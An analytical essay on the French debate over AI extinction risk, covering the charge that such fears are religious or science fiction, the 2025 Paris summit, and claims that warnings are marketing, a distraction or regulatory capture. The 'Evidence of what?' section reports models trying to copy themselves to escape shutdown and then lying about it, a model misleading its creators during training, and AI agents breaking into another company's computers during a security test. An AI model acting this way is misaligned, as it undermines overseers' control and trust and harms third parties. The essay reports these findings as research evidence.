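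Mensch called the fascination of American technology bosses "very religious", which may well be true of some of them, though he was probably describing a mood more than offering a proof. He did not dismiss AI in general, and said that workers would need to retrain within about two years instead of ten. Hogg notes that Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe, which might partly explain why he dismissed AI's more worrying possibilities.

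### Ganascia's myth of the Singularity

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had made a much fuller case seven years earlier in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). The Singularity is the supposed moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and starts to improve too fast for people to follow. The book's blurb describes this idea as a new millenarianism, a belief that the world is about to give way to a completely different age. Ben-Ari (2017), reviewing the book in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution*, was struck by its parallel with the monotheistic religions and their promise of a better world.

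Ganascia set out his reasons for rejecting the danger in an article the following year, in The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They come to roughly this:

1. "Artificial intelligence" can mean a science, which began at Dartmouth College in 1956 and tries to reproduce mental functions on computers, or it can mean an artificial being that competes with us.
2. The artificial being comes from old legends, such as the golem of Jewish folklore, and from science fiction. No experiment or observation supports it.
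3. Machines are autonomous only in a technical sense. A chain of physical causes leads from the information they take in to the decision they make.
4. They have no will of their own, and they remain subject to the objectives we give them.
5. So they pose no existential threat to humanity.

The conclusion depends mostly on the claim that machines have no will of their own, which people who fear AI can accept. The paperclip machine and the machines that worried Wiener have none either. They are dangerous because they pursue the objectives we gave them.

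Ganascia also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He writes that sixty years of research have neither proved nor disproved the conjecture that computers can reproduce every mental function, and he calls it "open and full of potential". If so, it is also an open question whether a machine could match people in every mental ability. He criticises early researchers for reckless predictions, citing Herbert Simon's 1958 claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But he notes in the same article that a computer beat the world champion in 1997, so Simon was right about the outcome, though wrong about the date by 29 years.

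Ganascia's case is stronger against the Singularity than against AGI, and he separated the two in an interview for Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024). Leroux and Larivée, two Montreal researchers who build on his book, explain one problem with the Singularity in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025). Believers often rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which amounts to roughly a billionfold increase over sixty years. But transistors can't shrink forever, so nobody can simply extend the curve until it reaches a superhuman mind. This is a good objection to a timetable like that of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has dated the Singularity to 2045. It doesn't affect Joe Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't rely on Moore's law.

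Leroux and Larivée also borrow Ganascia's term *pompier pyromane*, a fireman who starts fires, to describe technology bosses who raise the alarm about machines they are paying to build. This accusation is about motives, and it would apply equally to people with no religious feelings.

### Prophecy in the newspapers

In *Robots vs algorithmes*, the French sociologists Crépel and Cardon (2022) looked for prophecy more systematically, in the American and British press. They collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms that 47 general news outlets published between 2015 and 2019. They trained a program on headlines they had labelled by hand, so that it could recognise critical ones. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, but "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. The program picked out 2,091 articles, about 7% of the total.

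Crépel and Cardon then mapped which terms appeared together in the same sentences, and split the map into two halves. The half they call "Robots" has 53% of the critical articles. In these articles, autonomous machines threaten "humankind", the typical verbs are "destroy", "enslave" and "replace", and the typical dates are "the next 50 years" or "this century". The other 47% are in the "Algorithms" half, where Facebook's news feed or a facial recognition system harms particular people, such as women, children or black patients, "this week" or in "recent months".

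They call the robot articles prophecy and the algorithm articles critique. They think critique is more useful politically because it identifies who is responsible and leads to demands for rules, whereas prophecy announces a disaster that nobody in particular has caused. They compare the shifting dates predicted for the disaster to the Second Coming of Christ, which is always said to be imminent.

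The "Robots" half of the criticism covers job losses, military drones, self-driving cars and sex robots as well as the apocalypse. The group of articles closest to extinction, "Future of AI", makes up 18% of the critical articles, or about 376, which is 1.3% of everything the researchers collected. They say their sample isn't representative, and filtering by headline will miss a frightening article with a dull title. On these figures, though, the newspapers were not preoccupied with the end of the world.

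The contrast between the two halves is also out of date. Crépel and Cardon saw the autonomous machine as a leftover from an older kind of AI. They thought deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, would not produce one, and they cited Yann LeCun in support. Companies have since used deep learning to build agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, so articles about autonomous machines can now report current events too.

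Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* covers the French press, analysing 13,795 articles published in nine national newspapers between 2012 and mid-2022. Warnings about AI became prominent in 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter about autonomous weapons. The English abstract of Crépel and Cardon's study describes what seems to be the same letter as a warning about existential risks, so people were already conflating the two subjects. From 2016 to 2019, 22.55% of the French material covered government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups, and another 18% covered the international economy and the big American and Chinese technology companies.

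About half of the articles Tsimpoukis studied came from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, which probably explains some of that emphasis. The study period ends a few months before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't cover how French newspapers treated the appeals of 2023. Tsimpoukis sorted the articles by subject, so the study doesn't measure how often French writers compared fear of AI to a religion.

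### Whether the likeness matters

The resemblance to religion is often real. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, compare the tweets, books and interviews of well-known AI figures with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. In both, they find a mixture of doom and rescue and a claim to see what is coming. They accept that none of the AI figures openly appeals to the biblical tradition, but suggest that these figures follow its pattern without noticing. This makes it hard to know what evidence would count against the comparison.

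A warning could exactly resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. Jeremiah, one of the prophets they mention, correctly warned the people of Jerusalem that Babylon would take their city.

The likeness can be a reason to trust people less, though. If members of a group believe something because their friends do, or postpone the predicted event whenever its date passes, without asking what went wrong, their confidence is very weak evidence that they are right. There is some evidence of this. According to Leroux and Larivée, the American writer Vernor Vinge expected the Singularity in 2023 and later changed the date to 2030. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, which was too early.

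These mistakes are a good reason to be sceptical of the next date from the same people. But a forecast that can turn out to be wrong is not much like an article of faith in that respect. Many people who worry about AI don't name a date, so the failure of Vinge's prediction doesn't refute their concerns.

### Whether the charge is particularly French

Americans have been making the religion charge for years, so France's secular and rationalist public culture cannot be its only source. That culture may contribute, since Mensch gave his atheism as a reason and an American chief executive might have been more careful. But Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist, called the Singularity an apocalyptic idea and a fantasy in the section of *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) headed *an apocalypse of self-abdication*. *About the "Singularity"* (2013), in the American literary magazine The Kenyon Review,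 treated Kurzweil's forecasts as prophecy and said that asking whether they were accurate missed the point. The science fiction charge is just as easy to find in the United States. When MacCarthy welcomed the result of the Paris summit, he wrote of policymakers' embarrassment at seeming to validate "science-fiction fears".

No study seems to compare how often people in France and the United States make the charge, so secularism may still make it a little more popular in France. But secularism can't be the main explanation, because Americans also find the argument persuasive.

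French critics are more distinctive when they associate the religion with a particular place. An essay in the Paris online review La Vie des idées (2025) calls transhumanism the main ideology of Silicon Valley and says it serves California's industries. Lanier, by contrast, was attacking the beliefs of people in his own profession, so he had no reason to treat those beliefs as foreign.

Not all French intellectuals dismiss the subject. In *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2026) take the view that one can at least sketch plausible answers to the question of how far AI will go. In May 2026, *Le Grand Continent* presented the views of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in Kentucky who thinks we are creating something capable of destroying us (Storchan, 2026, *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*).

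### "Science, not Science Fiction"

The charge that existential risk is science fiction reached its largest audience at the Paris summit of February 2025. Anne Bouverot organised the summit as Macron's special envoy, and her agenda didn't mention the possibility of AI escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she told an interviewer beforehand. She described the time of the Bletchley Park summit as "a bit of a science fiction moment". The national AI commission she co-chaired had already called the existential threat hypothetical in 2024.

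Bouverot said at the opening ceremony that it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI, according to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). She didn't mention extinction in that sentence, and may only have meant that people should get on with using the technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, understood the opening address as a message to delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He wrote this in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI.

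The organisers also hung banners in the main hall with the slogan "Science, not Science Fiction". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe the banners in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and complain that the organisers sidelined the 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, a research survey that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Ó hÉigeartaigh says the report was discussed in a back room. All three work on AI risk and wanted a different summit, but it was odd to treat scientists this way at an event promoting science.

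The summit's optimism wasn't especially French. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told attendees, "The biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

Some fears about AI belong in fiction, at least for now. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* puts worries about AI consciousness and free will in that category, but it also criticises the summit for treating safety as an afterthought. A machine could do something its makers didn't intend without having consciousness or free will.

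Fiction has also influenced the field. In an official French report in 2018, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani said that AI research was inseparable from the fears and fantasies around it, including those from novels and films. Kyrou (2018), in *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, thinks this fits the Californian technology giants perfectly. But the influence goes both ways. Crépel and Cardon mention that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so a researcher's fear that resembles the film may have come from researchers in the first place. In any case, an idea's appearance in fiction doesn't determine whether it is possible, just as Jules Verne's 1865 novel about sending men to the moon had no bearing on whether anyone could really go.

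### Evidence of what?

Nobody can observe human extinction in advance, so a claim of "no evidence" is meaningful only if it refers to the steps that might lead to it, such as AI systems deceiving people or resisting being switched off. By that standard, Bouverot's statement was already too strong when she made it.

In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put several leading models in a fictional situation where they faced shutdown. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server. They failed, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why they had tried. The same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its creators during training.

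The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and 30 countries backed, came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. It gave Bouverot some support by reporting broad agreement that the AI systems of the time weren't capable enough to escape human control. But it also reported that experts disagreed widely about the next several years, with some thinking loss of control implausible and others thinking it likely.

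Capabilities were also changing quickly. On a test built from real software engineering work, the share of problems solved by the best model rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% by December. Any statement about what AI systems could do "today" would soon be out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's real computers during a security test, as the evaluator METR later confirmed.

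The critics' best reply is that a model that lies in a staged test hasn't shown that it could cause human extinction by surviving on its own, hiding from everyone looking for it and then defeating every government on Earth. The researchers also devised the scenario, and a model that has learned from thousands of stories about rebellious robots may simply be imitating one.

How much the tests should change our minds depends on how surprising the results would be if AI were safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. They would expect to see this kind of misbehaviour 90% of the time if it is. If they would also expect to see it 60% of the time when AI is not heading for catastrophe, because models imitate stories, then after the tests the chance should be

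(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 3%,

which is hardly any change. But if they had thought a safe AI would misbehave like this only 10% of the time, the same results should raise the chance to about 16%. People who expected deception all along and people who think it's just play-acting can therefore look at the same experiment and reasonably react very differently.

The point about imitation is weaker once a model has access to real computers. If an agent breaks into a company's network because it is copying a character in a novel, the company still has to deal with the break-in. But a break-in is far from the end of humanity, and Thorstad is right that somebody has to argue for each step in between.

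Bouverot said she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, but experts disagreed about loss of control. Bengio thinks the possible harm is severe enough to justify applying the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before scientists agree about it. France put that principle into its constitution in 2005, though only for damage to the environment.

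## Extinction talk as marketing and as a distraction

Thibault Prévost, like Ganascia, compares the people who announce the end of the world to religious figures, but he thinks they are mostly selling something. Prévost is a freelance journalist who covers technology for French media, including the press-criticism site Arrêt sur images. His book *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) is subtitled *Pourquoi la Silicon Valley nous vend l'apocalypse* ("Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse").

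French critics of extinction talk usually call it both marketing and a distraction. They say AI companies warn of doom because doing so makes their products look powerful and attracts investment. They also say the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as job losses, energy use, biased decisions and surveillance. Either claim can be true without the other, since the first is about the speakers' motives and the second is about the effect on listeners.

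The claims are also slightly in tension. An executive who wants to impress investors and keep regulators away needs investors to believe that the product is enormously powerful and regulators to believe that the danger is far off. But both groups hear the same public statements, and a politician who believes that a product could kill everyone has a strong reason to regulate it now.

### What the French critics say

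Prévost starts from 2023, when, according to his publisher, the people who had got richer by developing ChatGPT and similar software warned that it might kill everyone and asked for a pause in research. Prévost thinks AI threatens civil society and people's freedoms because of the men who control it, but he doesn't believe it can end the world.

The French blurb for *Les prophètes de l'IA* in OverDrive's library catalogue describes start-ups that now sell investors the idea that the end times are near. It describes the "prophets" as mostly white men from places like Stanford, Oxford, Harvard and MIT, including researchers and philosophers as well as bosses and billionaires. This mix makes it harder to explain extinction talk as marketing, since a philosopher on a university salary has no product to sell.

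The publisher's summary also conflates the two appeals of 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the March letter, which asked for a moratorium. They signed the one-sentence statement in May, which didn't ask for one. Elon Musk did sign the March letter, and he is a much better example for Prévost because he had just founded his own AI company, xAI.

Three French publications took up the theme in October 2026. In NVO, Clément Pouré focuses mainly on the political influence that technology bosses gain by frightening people. Benoit, in Blast, adds that extinction talk attracts investors' money and draws attention away from energy use and job losses. He also complains that the risk is deliberately vague. This is a reasonable criticism of some executives, because a company that warns of an unspecified catastrophe hasn't committed itself to any particular safeguard.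 It is less fair to someone like Joe Carlsmith, who breaks the case for the danger into six claims that anyone can dispute.

The people Benoit groups together don't obviously have the same interests. A boss who asks for guardrails may gain from the alarm, but an engineer who quits gives up a very good salary.

In an article for Synth, a French online magazine about the politics of technology, Fourquet and Cattan warn of a danger to democracies. The title refers to the true AI apocalypse and adds "Nos âmes servies sur un plateau" (our souls served on a platter). Their argument depends much less on anyone's motives than Pouré's or Benoit's does, because AI could damage democracies even if every executive who warns of extinction is sincere.

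Atlantico, a news site well to the right of these three, treated the danger as an open question, whereas NVO had given its answer in the headline. In *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), a 41-minute read, Atlantico asked five commentators what AI systems can really do, whether they could escape human control and how credible the 10% estimate is. The five included the economist Julien Pillot and Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who has argued for years that machines will outdo human brains.

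But Atlantico soon published the suspicious view too. The next day it ran *Operation IApocalypse* (2026), an opinion piece about a researcher's viral tweet on the end of humanity. The piece presents the tweet's success as orchestrated and the fear as useful to certain interests. A day later Atlantico published *L'alerte Coxon décodée, manipulation médiatique et enjeux géopolitiques de l'IA* (2026), about Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had set off much of the month's alarm. This article calls the reaction manipulated and links it to the race between the United States and China.

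If somebody did pay to spread the tweet, it could have been a company that wanted to look powerful or campaigners who want governments to stop that company. Coordinated publicity is therefore weak evidence for the marketing claim until we know who coordinated it. It also doesn't show why Coxon resigned.

Prévost returned to the subject mid-month in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026), a column for Arrêt sur images. He called the coverage a failure of journalism that delighted the industry. His examples of media panic include a hack by a "civilisation" of machines, which seems to mean the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The agents did break into another company's computers, though reporters may well have described it breathlessly. This makes it an odd example of a fantasy that hides present harms, since the break-in was itself a present harm and also some evidence about loss of control.

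### What a company would do if the fear were only a pitch

Investment figures are the critics' best evidence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues report that investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, the year the two appeals appeared. That was nearly eight times as much as in 2022. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so investors had just watched millions of people start using it and had little need of extinction warnings to take an interest.

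Companies that dismissed the fear of extinction also did well financially. Mistral, whose head calls AGI talk religious, raised €105 million in June 2023, when it was a few weeks old and had no product. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, gained more from the AI boom than almost any other company. Its head, Jensen Huang, said in July 2026 that the idea that AI could end humanity was completely absurd, and Developpez.com used his words as a headline: *« L'idée que l'IA pourrait mettre fin à l'humanité est une absurdité totale »*.

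Rochefort (2026), in *À contre-courant, Jensen Huang balaie toutes les craintes sur l'IA*, asks whether Huang's company has any interest in voicing fears about AI. Bosses may have a commercial interest in what they say about the risk, so neither Huang's reassurance nor another boss's alarm is much evidence of how serious it is, and we need other evidence.

Huang also called it absurd to think that AI would destroy half of American jobs. Job losses are one of the present harms that extinction talk is supposed to distract from, so his remarks show that a chief executive can dismiss both extinction and unemployment.

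Like Huang, other dangerous industries have usually played down their risks. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) opens with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where the heads of American cigarette companies discussed the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Kayser-Bril, the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, says that other industries copied them, and that even nuclear companies always played down the risk of an accident. He thinks AI executives have invented the opposite trick of exaggerating a future danger to make the current ones look small.

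But if denying danger has been so profitable for so long, an executive who volunteers that his product might kill everybody may simply believe it. Kayser-Bril's best answer is that a smoker who believes a health warning might stop buying cigarettes, but people don't cancel a chatbot subscription because of what a much better machine might do in 2035. The executive's warning therefore loses his company few sales, which makes it weak evidence that he is sincere.

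Kayser-Bril also points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter followed it. This looks very bad for Musk, who started a new company. It is weaker evidence that the others were insincere, because the letter asked for a pause by all the main developers, and someone can sincerely want everyone to stop without wanting to stop alone.

Personal sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. The following year Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let former employees keep them. He then founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that received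 a grant from Jaan Tallinn's fund, so he did eventually make a career of warning people, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

Swoboda and colleagues mention that in July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting the authorities to safety risks. If that is true, it counts against the idea that the company spreads fear to advertise itself, because a company doing so would want its engineers to talk publicly about their fears.

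A company that sincerely fears its own product might still want to control the message. It could encourage people to say that the product is so powerful that only very careful people should build it, which is good advertising, while suppressing any suggestion that the product is dangerous and the company is being careless. This version of the marketing claim is harder to refute than Prévost's because it allows that the fear may be real.

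Delays are also ambiguous. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version until November, saying that people might misuse it to produce fake news and spam. The delay drew enormous attention, and many researchers called it a stunt at the time. Holding back a research project that earns nothing costs a company very little, though. A delay is much harder to call advertising when the product is finished, customers are waiting to pay for it and rivals are ready to take them.

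The timing is some evidence against the marketing explanation. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before OpenAI was founded and several years before it had anything to sell. He may have found the fear commercially useful since then, but he can't have invented it to sell ChatGPT.

Bengio and Russell had also worried in public without a product to sell. This rules out the idea that the fear is only marketing, which is roughly what a title like "why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse" suggests. Particular companies may still have used the fear as marketing at particular moments.

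### Do frightening headlines make people forget present harms?

The distraction claim is easier to test, at least as it applies to ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

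Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the groups' reactions.

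The participants then rated various outcomes by how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, or how serious they would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms lower than people who have read nothing.

| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected *P* value |
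|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Their seriousness | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Their seriousness | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A *P* value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected theirs upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce a few striking results by luck. Researchers usually take an effect seriously when the value is below 0.05.

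Only one of the seven results is clearly below that threshold, and it counts against the critics, since the extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The result that best supports the critics is the drop of 0.42 points in how serious people thought those harms would be. It narrowly misses the threshold, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But it disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate all the statements instead of one from each category.

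The extinction headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points out of five in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but people still thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

These are small effects from one short reading session. The experiments can't show what months of alarming coverage would do, and French readers might react differently from American and British ones. The main questions also asked for ratings, so a reader could give both extinction and surveillance nine out of ten. Such ratings don't measure whether articles about extinction take up time she would otherwise spend reading about surveillance.

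### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues don't rely on an experiment. They try to reconstruct the argument that critics make in the press, including a 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, and then check each part. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so a suspicious reader should check their reasoning too. They state the argument roughly like this:

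1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI
   - it lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves
   - it lets companies focus public discussion on future risks
   - it leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI systems
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
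3. So it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending extinction talk has to reject one of them. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

They accept that investment rose, but say that ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply. They add that more investment could fund work on both present and future problems. That is true in principle, but companies mostly raise money to build bigger models, which use more energy, so Benoit could fairly answer that the investment worsens one of the present harms he cites.

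Swoboda and colleagues attribute executives' prominence to their wealth and power, and point out that tobacco and energy executives were also prominent, though they did not predict the end of the world. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who push for self-regulation can draw attention away from current harms.

They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Sundar Pichai called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. Companies care about present harms that embarrass them. But the example is somewhat weak evidence, because Google had no choice once the pictures had spread online. It doesn't show what companies talk about when they aren't under public pressure.

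The evidence about politicians is better. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one that dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. If talk of extinction had pushed everything else aside, we would expect politicians to have done more about catastrophic risks and less about these other problems.

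Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't fixed. Worrying about a very large risk may lead people to look at the smaller ones that contribute to it. They admit some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning training data, which may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while talk of extinction was rising. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest in everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 1,000 the next, 300 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms has grown fivefold, but its share has halved. A critic could say that talk of extinction displaced articles on present harms, while a defender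 could say that it attracted readers to AI coverage in general. To decide between them, we would need to know how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues have also made the argument easier to attack by putting all four effects into one premise, although the critics don't need all four. If talk of extinction changed what governments worked on, that would be enough to distract them, whatever its effect on investment.

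### What reaches a minister's desk

Critics can accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's findings and still argue that extinction talk distracts policymakers, because the experiments tested only survey respondents. People may go on worrying about their jobs while their ministers attend a summit on rogue AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

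This reply has some force, because ministers have limited time. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risks in public, notes that extinction from AI had come up in the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. A few years earlier, hardly any politicians discussed it.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, suggests why politicians might like the subject. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so a minister can oppose it without making enemies. Rules about police surveillance or automated hiring, by contrast, divide voters and threaten existing businesses. Companies can also discuss extinction comfortably, since it costs them nothing in the near term. Their profits are safe unless the machines escape control, in which case profits would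 no longer matter.

Loi and colleagues think that work on present and future harms could in theory help each other. They say this no longer works when longtermists multiply a tiny probability by countless future people, because no present harm can outweigh the result. That is a fair objection to longtermists, but it doesn't apply to people who fear that AI may kill them and who can weigh that risk against others in the ordinary way.

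Loi and colleagues take their evidence about agendas from Washington. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows how a donor can get close to power. But only one of the nine private AI forums the Senate held in 2023 had doomsday scenarios in its title. Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

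Kayser-Bril takes his evidence from the European Commission, whose 2021 documents, he says, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He adds that a few months afterwards she pushed to water down the AI Act. The speech is a good example of extinction talk reaching the top of a government. His claim about the AI Act fits the record less well, because the Commission made its main proposal to loosen the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. By then it argued that European companies needed simpler rules to compete, which has nothing to do with extinction.

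In France the distraction claim is weaker still. The government's AI commission told readers not to be afraid, and Anne Bouverot left loss of control off the agenda of the Paris summit. At that summit Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI, much of it for data centres, which use a lot of electricity. If French ministers were neglecting AI's energy use in February 2025, it was probably because they wanted growth rather than because they were worried about extinction. Pajot's study for Ifri (2024) lists the race for power, the fear of falling behind and extinction among the stories that shape AI policy, and the first two seem to have had much more influence on French governments.

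Jean-Philippe Ardouin's question in parliament moved from the pause letter to the safety of young people online, a small French example of the alarm spreading to present harms. One deputy's question doesn't prove much, but it fits Swoboda and colleagues' claim that a frightening risk can draw attention to other risks.

Some French writers make the subtler claim that talk of dangerous machines hides the people who run them. An essay in La Vie des idées quotes the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who complained that propaganda about thinking machines concealed the decision-makers behind the machine's anonymity. Without denying that AI is risky, the essay argues that we have posed the problem badly and should be discussing an industrial revolution that automates intellectual work, rather than the arrival of a digital mind.

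The sociologist Dominique Boullier worries that prophets of doom inflate the problem so much that citizens feel powerless, when they could still choose smaller, more explainable systems and attack AI companies while they are young and fragile. Some people probably do react to predictions of doom by giving up. But the members of Pause IA believe the predictions and have responded by campaigning against the same companies.

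## Extinction talk as a way to shut out competitors

In June 2026 Arthur Mensch, who had already complained that his American competitors were religious about AI, accused them of "marketing de la peur" (the marketing of fear). OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments to regulate AI, and franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that he thought they simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up.

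Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The Chicago economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often seek regulation, partly because it keeps newcomers out. The charge is easier to test than one of insincerity, because companies that lobby usually leave some record of what they asked for.

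### Mensch's argument

Mensch developed the accusation over several months. In February 2026, at the New Delhi summit, he told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter that warnings about extreme risks were mostly distraction tactics. He called those risks science fiction and said the real danger was that AI assistants would influence how people think and vote.

In May he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. The minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), record him saying that regulation favours big companies because it creates an extra cost that only fairly solid companies can bear. He was answering the idea that Europe could use rules to defend itself against American firms, but his point also applies to safety rules. In September, as calls to slow down and regulate AI multiplied in the United States, Mistral accused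 some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026).

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic warn of extreme dangers and ask for regulation.
2. Regulation weighs more heavily on small firms than on large ones.
3. So regulation would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors like Mistral.
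4. That is why they ask for it.
5. So governments should ignore the warnings.

The fourth claim doesn't follow from the third. A company that makes fire doors profits from fire regulations, but its managers may also want to prevent deaths. The fifth doesn't follow from the fourth either, because a danger can be real even when the people warning about it profit from the remedy. The first three claims do give governments a reason to be suspicious of rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have drafted.

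He has also made remarks that do not fit easily with the conclusion. In late September he told the American broadcaster CNBC that the debate in the United States had been a cover for the "negligence" of some competitors. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that he then explained why companies need systems to contain AI agents, which can "do things that you do not expect" when they have many tools. Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring systems for this purpose.

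But a company can only be negligent about a danger that exists. Mensch presumably means that the danger is an ordinary engineering problem that a careful company can manage. That is a reasonable position, but his disagreement with Anthropic's Dario Amodei would then be about how large the danger is and how well anyone can contain it.

### When a rule helps the firms that have to obey it

Mensch gave the inquiry an example of the second claim from his own company. Mistral started with about fifteen people and now has about 1,000 employees, five of whom work on complying with European rules on subjects such as personal data, copyright and AI. He called this tedious but manageable, and said it would frighten someone just starting a company.

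The table below assumes that each compliance employee costs €150,000 a year and that a start-up needs five and a giant fifty. The €1 billion budget is what Mensch said Mistral was spending on research and development in 2026. The other two budgets are made up.

| Company | Yearly budget | Cost of compliance staff | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with 15 people | €3 million | €0.75 million | 25% |
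| Company like Mistral | €1 billion | €0.75 million | 0.075% |
| American giant | €20 billion | €7.5 million | 0.04% |

This probably exaggerates the start-up's problem, since it could hire a lawyer for a few days a month. But Mensch is right that the cost hurts small companies most, because it doesn't grow with the company.

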